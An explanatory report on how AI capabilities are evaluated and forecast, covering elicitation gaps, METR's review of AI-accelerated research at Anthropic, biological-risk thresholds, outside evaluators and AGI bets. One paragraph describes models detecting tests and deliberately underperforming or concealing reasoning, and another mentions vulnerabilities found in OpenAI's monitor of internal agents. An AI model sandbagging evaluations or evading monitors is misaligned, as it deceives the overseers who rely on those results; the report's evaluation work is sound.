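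Suppose testers think there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous ability. A model with the ability would pass an easy test 99% of the time, and a model without it would pass 20% of the time. If the model fails, the chance that it has the ability drops to about 0.1%. If it passes, the chance rises to 35%, which is worrying but far from proof. Now suppose models improve until even those without the ability pass 95% of the time. A pass then leaves the chance at about 10%, so the test has become saturated and the testers have to look for other evidence.

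How reassuring a failure is also depends on how well the testers elicit the model's abilities. If they used poor prompts or tools, a model with the dangerous ability might pass the first test only 70% of the time. A failure would then leave a 4% chance that the model had the ability, nearly 30 times the earlier figure. Developers therefore allow a margin for poor elicitation, but they have no reliable way to calculate it. OpenAI nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games with two settings, and nobody knew how large the gap was until it tried them.

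In October 2024 Anthropic reported that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. It thought the risk of greatly underestimating the models' capabilities was low. Its policy at the time required a buffer for models trained with up to six times as much effective computing power, a measure that combines computing power with improvements in algorithms. Anthropic had not designed its tests in one domain to establish this buffer, and admitted that its methods could not predict one with confidence.

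A model may also fail a test on purpose. Models can sometimes detect that they are being tested, and one that had learned to avoid restrictions might hide an ability. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, it read samples of the model's private reasoning and asked OpenAI about its training, including whether any of it might have taught the model to conceal its reasoning. METR found signs that GPT-5 sometimes detected that it was being tested, but did not think deliberate underperformance had changed METR's conclusion that the model was unlikely to pose a catastrophic risk. This check works only if the written reasoning reflects how the model reaches its answers and the developer's replies are accurate, and both are harder to confirm than a test score.

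### Staff surveys

By early 2026, developers could no longer rule out much with tests of AI research ability. In February, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the research threshold then in force, but said that confidence in such decisions required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Benzinga (2026) reported that by August Anthropic's most concrete task-based evaluations had begun to saturate, and that the company was less confident in its judgement of how much AI was speeding up research.

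Anthropic has partly filled the gap by asking its staff. For Claude Opus 4.5, it surveyed 18 employees, mostly heavy users of its coding tool. The median estimate of the productivity gain was twofold, and the mean was more than threefold because a few people gave very high answers. None thought the model could fully replace a junior researcher. Because the sample was small and overrepresented heavy users, the survey could show that some staff found the model very useful, but not how much faster the company was working.

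METR found a later survey unconvincing too. In its May *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR criticised the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and noted that people had given poorly calibrated answers to similar surveys before. It also objected that Anthropic had neglected the possibility that AI would greatly speed up research before it could fully automate it. Much of the other evidence, METR noted, was not public, including internal tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration.

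Staff estimates of a model's productivity gain depend heavily on how the question is worded. Anthropic's staff put the gain from Mythos Preview at about fourfold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes making that number concrete by asking whether the company would be equally happy to give up AI if every technical employee could instead work four hours for each hour that passed. The extra time would have to help with meetings and thinking as well as coding. Redwood, which researches AI safety, considered a gain of that size very unlikely. An employee who answered "four times" may have been thinking only of the tasks on which the model helps.

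People's memories may not be much better. In METR's spring 2026 survey of technical workers, respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable a year later, and they expected 2.5 times by March 2027. The first estimate refers to the period of METR's trial, in which experienced software developers worked more slowly with AI. The two studies don't contradict each other, because they covered different people and measured different things, but an AI developer who relied only on surveys could miss such a slowdown.

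### Claude Mythos 5.2 and new biological weapons

Anthropic already treated Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, as having crossed CB-1. For Mythos 5.2 in November, the open question was whether the model had crossed CB-2, and Anthropic decided that it had not.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the main evidence from the system card. Teams used Mythos 5.2 on two scenarios, one involving bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and the other rare earths. Graders estimated that people would need 15 working days to reproduce the teams' reports without the model, compared with 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model.

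The savings were large, but the reports were not very practical. No report produced with this or any earlier model had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model often cited studies that were only superficially relevant and overstated the originality of minor variations on existing work. Anthropic concluded that the model was very good at reviewing literature and analysing data, but poor at judging which ideas were new and which technical details mattered. This finding supports the decision, because CB-2 concerns the judgement of rare specialists rather than the time a team spends reading.

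Anthropic itself disclosed a weakness in the evidence. Teams reported significant problems with the product and its tools, which were not necessarily caused by the model. If better software would have led to more feasible reports, the results understate the model's capability.

Mowshowitz agreed with the decision but wanted to know what score would have changed it. Each new model does somewhat better, and each time Anthropic judges that the improvement is not enough. He expects someone to eventually find a way around the models' weaknesses, leading to a step change, and he is "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance". The disclosed problems with the tools make this worry more concrete, because a small number of teams working for a couple of days could miss an ability that appears only with better software or more time.

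The decision on the previous model, Mythos 5.1, also depended mainly on tests carried out by people. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence for the decision, found that most of the argument rested on the model's failure to provide good strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated technical advice during red-teaming. The newest automated test for CB-2, a task about designing RNA sequences, was from May. Expert exercises are more realistic than automated tests, but a company can't easily repeat one with every new model, prompt and set of tools.

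Intermediate thresholds would answer part of Mowshowitz's complaint. With a single final threshold, a developer can treat any missing skill as a reason to conclude that the model has not crossed it. A developer could instead announce that a feasibility score of 5 out of 10 would trigger some extra precautions, even if the model lacked other necessary skills. Anthropic's policy says that earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds may be sensible for AI research, though it doesn't set any.

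Testers can also check whether a model's written help leads to success in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Access to mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks. The trial is useful evidence for CB-1, which concerns people with little training, because a written test can't measure whether someone can carry out instructions by hand.

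However, a trial this small can miss a real effect if few people finish. If 5 out of 75 people succeed without AI and 10 out of 75 succeed with it, the success rate has doubled, but a difference at least this large would arise by chance about one time in six. The trial also took place more than a year before Mythos 5.2 and did not involve experts, so it gives little evidence about whether that model has crossed CB-2.

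### METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic

The threshold for AI research is easier to study directly, because Anthropic already does that research itself. METR's November assessment covered whether the company was improving its models faster than before and how much of any speedup was due to AI.

The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked from 12 August to 29 October on estimating how fast Anthropic is improving its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and saw data on training, computing power, headcount, AI use and the benchmark scores of unreleased models. Anthropic could turn down requests for information. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR did not try the unreleased models or ask to.

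METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, though not everyone on the team agreed. The evidence that readers can see comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 times also plausible |
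| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5–2.8) |
| AECI, other reasonable analyses | 1.1–2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range in the third row comes from choices such as which distribution of task difficulty to assume, and most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. Lewis found the same problem in Epoch's index.

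METR included unreleased models and dated each model from when most Anthropic employees could use it, instead of from its public launch. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI building better AI) that with only the public models, one can argue that there was a single jump when the first Mythos model appeared and no lasting change in pace. The later internal models make a lasting change more likely, so an outside observer who tracked only launches would have had much weaker evidence for it.

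METR gave two possible reasons why the figure for all developers was lower. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. METR also warned that Anthropic's benchmarks were becoming saturated and that the acceleration might not extend to tasks that are hard to define or grade.

The cause of the acceleration is less certain still. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, although other factors had probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025. One researcher said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to program and now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the most important factor. Anthropic's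 staff did not agree on AI's share of the acceleration.

In informal polls on the company's Slack, employees voted with emoji on how much faster the best internal model made them at their own work, and the average answer was 12 times. METR considered this very loose evidence. Even if the figure were accurate, a researcher who can write an experiment 12 times faster still has to wait for it to run, and may learn nothing from it.

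### What the redactions hide

Most of METR's best evidence is missing from its public report because Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information. Readers can't see certain intermediate measures, the estimates of algorithmic progress, or the details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR saw no bottleneck, such as a shortage of computing power or data, that would stop progress from accelerating further (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). This is one of the report's most important findings, but outsiders can't check the analysis behind it.

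Anthropic said it redacted the information because it could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the company's scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made the report harder to check. Anthropic's reason is plausible, since a company that wants the industry to slow down would not want to publish research methods. But the same reason would apply to almost any detailed evidence that AI research is accelerating, so future assessments will probably be hard to check too.

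Trust in the estimate of a doubling therefore depends on trust in METR. METR took no payment, although Anthropic provided free use of its models for the work. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions. However, Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that they just found what they expected to find.

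Midway through the project, before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and improving capabilities.

### Whether Anthropic has crossed its research threshold

Anthropic stated in its public Risk Report in August that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. The private version was less definite, according to Brinsa. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but Anthropic still considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version, and judged that the public report understated the acceleration overall.

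METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. A few days later, it released Mythos 5.2 without declaring that it had met the threshold.

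Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. Mowshowitz also objected to Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.2.

The estimate is far too uncertain to distinguish a factor of 1.9 from the threshold of 2. The comparison period matters more. Under Anthropic's policy, progress has to be twice as fast as in the fastest extended period without much help from AI, measured over at least three generations of models. Suppose Anthropic's models used to gain 10 points a year on average and 12 in the best such period, and now gain 19. Progress would be 1.9 times as fast as the average but only about 1.6 times as fast as the best period. METR noted that Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which may make the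 recent increase look larger.

The other conditions favour Cotra's reading. Anthropic only has to "observe or expect" a doubling, so it doesn't need to be certain of one. AI only has to be a plausible and substantial cause, and METR's estimate of 80% is well above what most people would call substantial. A reasonable person could decide either way on the published evidence. Since the threshold is meant as an early warning, that uncertainty is a good reason to take the precautions rather than wait for clear evidence.

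Those precautions include better security, thorough logging of AI development inside the company, and published reports with outside review. Anthropic describes some of its goals in these areas as public targets rather than firm commitments. Crossing the threshold does not require the company to stop training models.

Cotra also explains how AI could make researchers many times faster while AI progress only doubles. An example in Anthropic's policy shows the first step. If computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a year, the combined gain is 3 × 3, or ninefold. Doubling the rate of progress means achieving two years' gains in one, or 9 × 9 = 81-fold. If computing power still grows only threefold, the remaining 27-fold gain has to come from better algorithms, which is three years of algorithmic progress at the old rate (3 × 3 × 3).

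Researchers also need computers to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour L and computing power for experiments K matter equally, so that

research output = √(L × K).

To triple the output with the same computing power, the company would need nine times as much labour. Cotra allows for algorithmic progress that is only two to three times as fast, which would require four to nine times as much labour. Faster research also uses up the easiest ideas sooner, so the necessary increase grows over time. Cotra's rough estimate for late 2026 is tenfold.

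That is close to the 12-fold gain in the Slack polls, but the match is weak confirmation because the polls were informal and the calculation's result depends on how much computing power matters relative to labour. The calculation mainly shows that the staff's answers and METR's estimate are compatible. It also shows why Anthropic had to specify which quantity has to double. If the threshold referred to researchers' productivity, Anthropic would have crossed it long before AI progress doubled.

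### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to work inside the leading AI companies, and OpenAI's Sam Altman supported giving them access similar to an employee's. Both companies had announced arrangements by mid-November, Anthropic in *An update on independent evaluators* and OpenAI in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

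| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each organisation |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions | Independent, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

Anthropic gives METR broad access, while its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. This makes it easier for METR to follow up unexpected findings, such as an internal model that staff already use but no public document mentions. OpenAI involves more organisations, so its evaluation depends less on one group's judgement, but an evaluator may have no right to investigate problems outside its agreed scope.

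Neither arrangement solves the problem of redactions. An evaluator can report that a developer's conclusion is wrong, but if the evidence is confidential, readers have to choose whom to believe. Mowshowitz suggests that the United States Congress subpoena METR's full report on Anthropic. Legislators could then check the conclusions without Anthropic having to reveal its methods to competitors.

Evaluators also need access for long enough to check that the problems they find have been fixed. Bot Mutiny describes an earlier three-week exercise at OpenAI in which METR and Redwood Research found vulnerabilities in the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents. OpenAI says it has fixed the vulnerabilities that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified this.

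## Bets, forecasts and criteria fixed in advance

Mowshowitz wanted to know what test result would have changed Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.2. People who argue about AGI rarely answer that kind of question either. Suppose researchers have proposed 20 reasonable tests for AGI and a model passes ten of them. An enthusiast can cite a pass and a sceptic a failure, and each may sincerely believe they have picked the test that matters. They can't pick tests to suit their views if they agree on one before anyone knows the result.

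Bets and forecasting questions require criteria agreed in advance, a deadline and someone to judge the outcome. They also make people say how confident they are.

### The bet between Marcus and Brundage

The ten tasks with which Gary Marcus answered Huang come from a bet with Miles Brundage, who expects fast progress and left OpenAI in October 2024 after six years. Marcus and Brundage published the terms on 30 December 2024 in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* If AI can do at least eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If it can't, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. At these odds, the bet is fair only if Brundage has a 91% (10/11) chance of winning. In January 2025, the 54 people who had answered Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17% chance.

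Both men agreed that success at eight tasks would be strong evidence that AI had become general. They left out robotics and ruled out using ten completely separate systems. The judges can count a task that nobody has tried if they think AI could do it at modest cost, such as $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work.

The judges will rule after the deadline. The last column of this table is only a reading of the public evidence in December 2026.

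| Task | Relevant evidence | Probable status |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film, including its jokes and plot twists | Little direct evidence | Open |
| Answer questions about a new novel | Forecasters gave 99% for success before 2030 | Probably feasible |
| Write short biographies and obituaries without invented facts | Models write fluently but still misuse sources | Open |
| Learn almost any new video game within hours | Astra played the hidden ARC-AGI-3 games more efficiently than most people | Feasible for simple games |
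| Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases | Earlier legal tools invented material in more than 17% of queries | Open |
| Reliably write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code | Agents complete software tasks that take people more than a day | Depends on "bug-free" |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre books | Little direct evidence | Open |
| Write an Oscar-calibre screenplay | Little direct evidence | Open |
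| Make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries | An OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem | Depends on "scientific" |
| Convert published proofs into a form that software can check | Astra did this for the Navier–Stokes proof | Probably feasible |

Marcus and Brundage describe the first four tasks as things an ordinary adult can do, the next two as expert work and the last four as close to the limits of human ability. Even if AI completes seven tasks, the first six and the proofs, Brundage will still need it to produce a prize-worthy book, screenplay or discovery to win. One reader commented under the announcement that those three tasks go well beyond AGI and that Marcus had probably got a good deal. Brundage could therefore lose the bet even if an AI system met several definitions of AGI.

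The judges would still have much to decide on the discovery task. There is no Nobel Prize for mathematics, so they would first have to decide whether a proof counts as a scientific discovery. They would also have to decide whether the proof is "paradigm-shifting", since a solution to a famous problem can leave the rest of the field largely unchanged. Marcus and Brundage allow little or no human involvement, but mathematicians had already chosen the Navier–Stokes problem and stated it precisely. The judges would also have to find out how much the proof cost.

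The coding task also requires judgment, though it sounds more objective. Large programs nearly always contain some mistakes. If each line has a 99.99% chance of being correct, a program of 10,000 lines has a 37% chance of containing no errors. For a 90% chance, the model could make only about one mistake in 95,000 lines. The judges could reasonably ignore a misaligned button, but then they would be deciding which bugs count. They would also have to set a success rate for "reliably" and separate original code from the "gluing together" of existing libraries, which the bet excludes.

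Marcus and Brundage clarified the proof task after the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns. They proposed testing the AI on 20 papers from different areas of mathematics and requiring success on all 20. A system that succeeds on 95% of such papers would pass only 36% of the time. The change is fair because they made it openly and long before the deadline, but it shows that they had not fully fixed the criterion when they made the bet.

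### The rules of a public question on AGI

The best-known AGI question on Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events, is *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020). The full rules appear in a copy of the same name on Manifold, a prediction market. They require a single system to meet four conditions.

Metaculus's first condition is a two-hour Turing test in which judges try to expose the AI using text, images and audio. Judges have usually taken GPT-4.5 for a human in conversation, but they did not have the two hours or the range of media that Metaculus requires. The condition has also become a poor measure of intelligence. A judge can expose a commercial model by asking for something its developer trained it to refuse. A judge can also notice that it knows too much and answers too fast, so a very capable system would have to hide some of its abilities to pass.

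The second condition requires the system to assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari racing car from written instructions, using robotic hands. Current systems are still weak at physical work, so they may well meet this condition last. This test is relevant if AGI is defined as being able to do most jobs, as in OpenAI's charter, but not if the definition covers only cognitive abilities.

The third condition is an average of at least 90% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school, university and professional subjects. The fourth is solving 90% of the interview-level programming problems in the APPS benchmark, with one attempt at each. Leading models already average above 90% on MMLU and can almost certainly meet the APPS condition, since METR finds they usually match or beat skilled people at coding. Both benchmarks have been public for years, so models may have seen the answers, and passing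 them is now weak evidence of general ability.

The system also has to be "unified". For example, it must be able to explain its answers and report on its progress with the car. This rules out a combination of four specialised programs. A language model can do the explaining, but only as part of the same system that builds the car.

Metaculus appears to have changed the third condition. Manifold's copy also requires at least 75% in every MMLU subject, but the version of the Metaculus page saved in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question* in February 2026 does not. There are good reasons to drop this minimum. If 30% of the official answers in a subject were wrong, a model that knew every correct answer would score about 70% and fail. But the change makes the criteria easier to meet, so forecasts made before and after it are not strictly comparable.

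A public demonstration of all four abilities would settle the question. So would a "confident credible statement" by the system's developer that it can meet the conditions, or a majority vote by the question's author and two experts the author picks. Accepting the developer's statement leaves much of the decision to a company with a commercial interest. Brockman's remarks about Astra would not qualify, because he never said that it met these conditions.

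In February 2025, forecasters' median date for this question was April 2030. A year later it was April 2033, although AI had progressed faster that year than most people expected. A likely reason is that the date depends on whichever condition takes longest to meet, and progress in mathematics and coding is weak evidence that AI will soon be able to build a model car. More people had also joined the forecast by then, and they may have been more sceptical from the start.

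Even a system that met all four conditions might not convince people. In April 2026, the Manifold market *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* gave a 76% chance that the market's creator would not be comfortable calling such a system AGI. The market had only seven traders, so it is weak evidence of what people think. Still, the Metaculus question may be too easy, because a system could meet every condition without being able to learn new skills, and it may also be too hard because of the car.

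Metaculus has an easier question about "weakly general" AI. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports business professor Ethan Mollick's claim that models had met three of its four conditions by February, leaving only a classic Atari game. One of the three was equivalent to winning a silver medal in the Loebner Prize, a Turing test competition that no longer runs. In March 2025, Metaculus resolved a separate question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021), as ambiguous. The creator of Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?* deleted their account, and traders had to discuss how to settle the market.

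### How forecasts have fared

Forecasts about benchmarks and company revenue are easier to check. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions by several groups. Superforecasters, who have excellent records in predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. When they expected something within six months, Todd would have allowed six to 18 months.

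| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best LiveCodeBench Pro score (programming), end of 2026 | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
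| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |
| Large effects on GDP and employment by now | Most forecasters: no | None so far |

Todd's benchmark forecasts were higher than most. In a late 2025 survey reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected a score of only 14% on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro in 2026.

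The biggest surprise came in mathematics. The estimate of 2054 comes from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. Todd gave only a 7% chance that AI would solve such a problem by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few to predict the breakthrough. Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

Todd gives two main reasons for his mistakes. In early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often picked a number halfway between the old and new trends. He also underestimated how quickly low scores can rise. On the kind of curve that Epoch uses, a rise from 2% to 4% is about as much improvement as a rise from 10% to 20%.

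These misses are not independent, because the same few models raised the scores on all the benchmarks and brought in the revenue. One mistake about the pace of progress could therefore make every forecast wrong. The results are good evidence that forecasters were too cautious in this period, but weaker evidence that they will be in the next. Superforecasters' poor results also don't show that experts are always more accurate. In a 2022 tournament described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate on short-run questions, and individual forecasters did no better than simple algorithms.

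The choice of forecasts can reverse the conclusion. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks what it considers the loudest public predictions. By September, it had settled five of them. Only one was right, the prediction that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The four misses included Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Predictions often become famous because they are bold, while Todd mostly used survey answers, which tend to be cautious. Five predictions are also too few to estimate how often famous predictions are right.

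Even a forecast about a benchmark result needs to name the source that will be used to settle it. In a spring 2026 survey, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert expected the longest 80% time horizon on METR's software tasks to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Todd counts three hours as reached in April, around the time the experts answered, but Huxiu put Astra's 80% horizon at 70 minutes in September. The forecast would be judged in opposite ways depending on which of these two sources was used.

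### Clean questions and important ones

The benchmark forecasts in Todd's table have clear outcomes, but they would be poor evidence about general intelligence even if all of them had been correct. Questions about effects on society matter more, but they take longer to settle, and people can dispute both what happened and whether AI caused it.

Planned Obsolescence (2026), a blog about AI forecasting, predicted in January that AI would not be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. By summer AI had proved dozens of theorems and the prediction seemed to have failed, but on a closer look the blog found the result more ambiguous. Acceptance by a top journal is better evidence of significant work than a benchmark score, but it also depends on editors, referees and someone submitting the paper.

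Forecasts are least useful when they concern something important but don't define it. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that the *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, predicts "AGI 2027" without a definition. The report has a good record of checking its predictions. It counted two of the previous year's ten as right, five as partly right and three as wrong, and a prediction was right only if every part came true. It can't apply that standard to its AGI prediction without specifying what the parts are.

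Lee contrasts this with LEAP, a panel of experts and superforecasters run by the Forecasting Research Institute. LEAP's question defines AGI as AI that outperforms the top 10% of experts in 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. The median forecast was 2050. Judges would know what to compare, although comparing AI with experts in so many occupations would be much harder than reading a score off a leaderboard.

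### The AI Futures Project's change of mind

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own research and becomes far more capable than people during 2027. The group has since moved its forecasts both later and earlier. By November 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for very strong AGI had moved from 2028 to 2030, and Eli Lifland's from 2031 to 2035. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) brought their forecasts for automated coding forward by about a year and a half, mainly because time horizons were growing faster than they had expected. Their forecasts changed little in August.

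The biggest change came on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow progress. Once such a system exists, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

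METR's report on Anthropic was the most important reason. If the pace of progress has doubled and AI is responsible for 80% of the acceleration, Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. One way to get this number is to apply the 80% on a logarithmic scale, since 2^0.8 is about 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November.

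They then used several methods to predict when the superhuman researcher would arrive.

| Method | Predicted arrival |
|---|---|
| Keep only the runs of their model that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's data on how many research tasks AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |

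The spread is fairly small, but the methods are not independent, since several rely on data from Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues warn that staff may overstate their gains. They published quickly and say the modelling may contain errors, though they doubt any would change the main conclusions. They also call their analysis of why the old model was wrong very preliminary.

A surprising measurement can mean that either the model or the measurement was wrong. Suppose the model's 4% was reasonable, and METR would report a doubling 70% of the time if the effect were this large and 10% of the time if it were smaller. The report should then raise the probability of an effect this large from 4% to about 23%. Lifland and colleagues went much further because they concluded that the model was wrong. That may be justified, since they had other evidence too, but METR's own estimate was very uncertain.

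Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, raises a stronger objection. METR's report concerns the automation of AI research. Many people who expect slower progress accept that AI may automate this work, but doubt that the resulting AI will soon outperform experts in every other field, where data may be slow to collect. The report gives them no reason to abandon that doubt. Tadepalli had earlier endorsed a more alarming reading of the same report.

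Earlier attempts to grade the *AI 2027* scenario had the same difficulty with the most important quantity. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had reached about 65% of the predicted pace, and later raised this to about 75%. A critic quoted by Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mostly reflected benchmark scores and data centre construction, while AI's boost to productivity was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. After METR's report, Lifland and colleagues put AI's effect on the pace of research five months ahead of the scenario. Some of that reversal may be real, but both figures are rough estimates of related quantities, not precise grades. Naam calculates that the scenario's 80% time horizons are still more than 100 times as long as those OpenAI and Google measured on their internal work.

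### METR's forecasting pilot

In 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a small pilot to find out which test results would bring forecasters' estimates closer together (METR, 2025). Eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that AI progress would become three times as fast, first without conditions and then assuming that models had passed certain tests.

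METR measured progress in "effective compute", the combined gain from computing power and better algorithms. The forecasters had to say whether effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

| Median forecast | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold acceleration | 20% | 8% |
| The same, if AI outperforms researchers on month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |
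| Each of four extreme effects on society | Above 18% | Below 0.5% |

If AI systems succeeded at month-long, open-ended research projects, most of the disagreement about acceleration would disappear, and nearly all the change would be in the superforecasters' views. If AI systems beat people on RE-Bench, a set of research tasks that take about a day, neither group's views would change much, because many already expected that by 2027.

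Time horizons of 27 hours are well short of a month of work, about 170 hours. If they keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will reach 170 hours in nine or ten months. But those horizons are measured on checkable tasks, so even then models might not outperform researchers on open-ended projects.

Assuming a threefold or even a tenfold acceleration raised both experts' and superforecasters' forecasts of extreme effects on society, but left a large gap between them. These effects included a disaster on the scale of COVID-19 and a halving or doubling of the world's energy use in a single year. The gap may have remained partly because the two groups imagined different things. Experts generally took a threefold acceleration to imply AGI, while superforecasters were split on this and expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent the worst effects.

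The pilot had 18 participants, some of whom disagreed by several orders of magnitude, so the medians could easily shift in a larger survey. METR also selected experts who had experience forecasting AI, and they may expect more dramatic change than other AI researchers do. The pilot is more useful for identifying a disagreement than for estimating how likely these events are.

### Opponents who wrote down what would change their minds

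In their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet and expect it to transform the economy gradually. In July 2025, Kapoor and one of the *AI 2027* authors attended a two-day workshop where participants looked for strongly held disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. That November, both sets of authors set out their shared views in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk.

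Narayanan, Kapoor and their opponents agreed that AI might match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks, including ARC-AGI-3, by 2027 or 2028. A perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 would therefore count against neither side. Narayanan and Kapoor think that such benchmarks have poor construct validity and that people will outperform AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. Their opponents accept the gap between benchmarks and real work but think it is smaller. Neither side would be very surprised if, at the end of 2029, AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris.

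Narayanan and Kapoor also specified what would count against their view. They will accept that their framework has failed or is no longer useful if "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything people can, but faster and cheaper, is developed and deployed within a decade. They also say they are more likely to be wrong if AI starts to improve itself recursively. These are real concessions, but the first would come very late, and the second depends on what counts as recursive self-improvement. METR's estimate that AI causes most of the acceleration at Anthropic is some evidence of such self-improvement, though people still direct the research.

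Much of the agreement between the two groups lasted only a year. Both had expected that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, but the *AI 2027* team now thinks it could well arrive before 2028. Both had also expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. AI's mathematical proofs of 2026 contradict this if mathematics counts as science. The judges of Marcus and Brundage's bet face the same question about mathematics.

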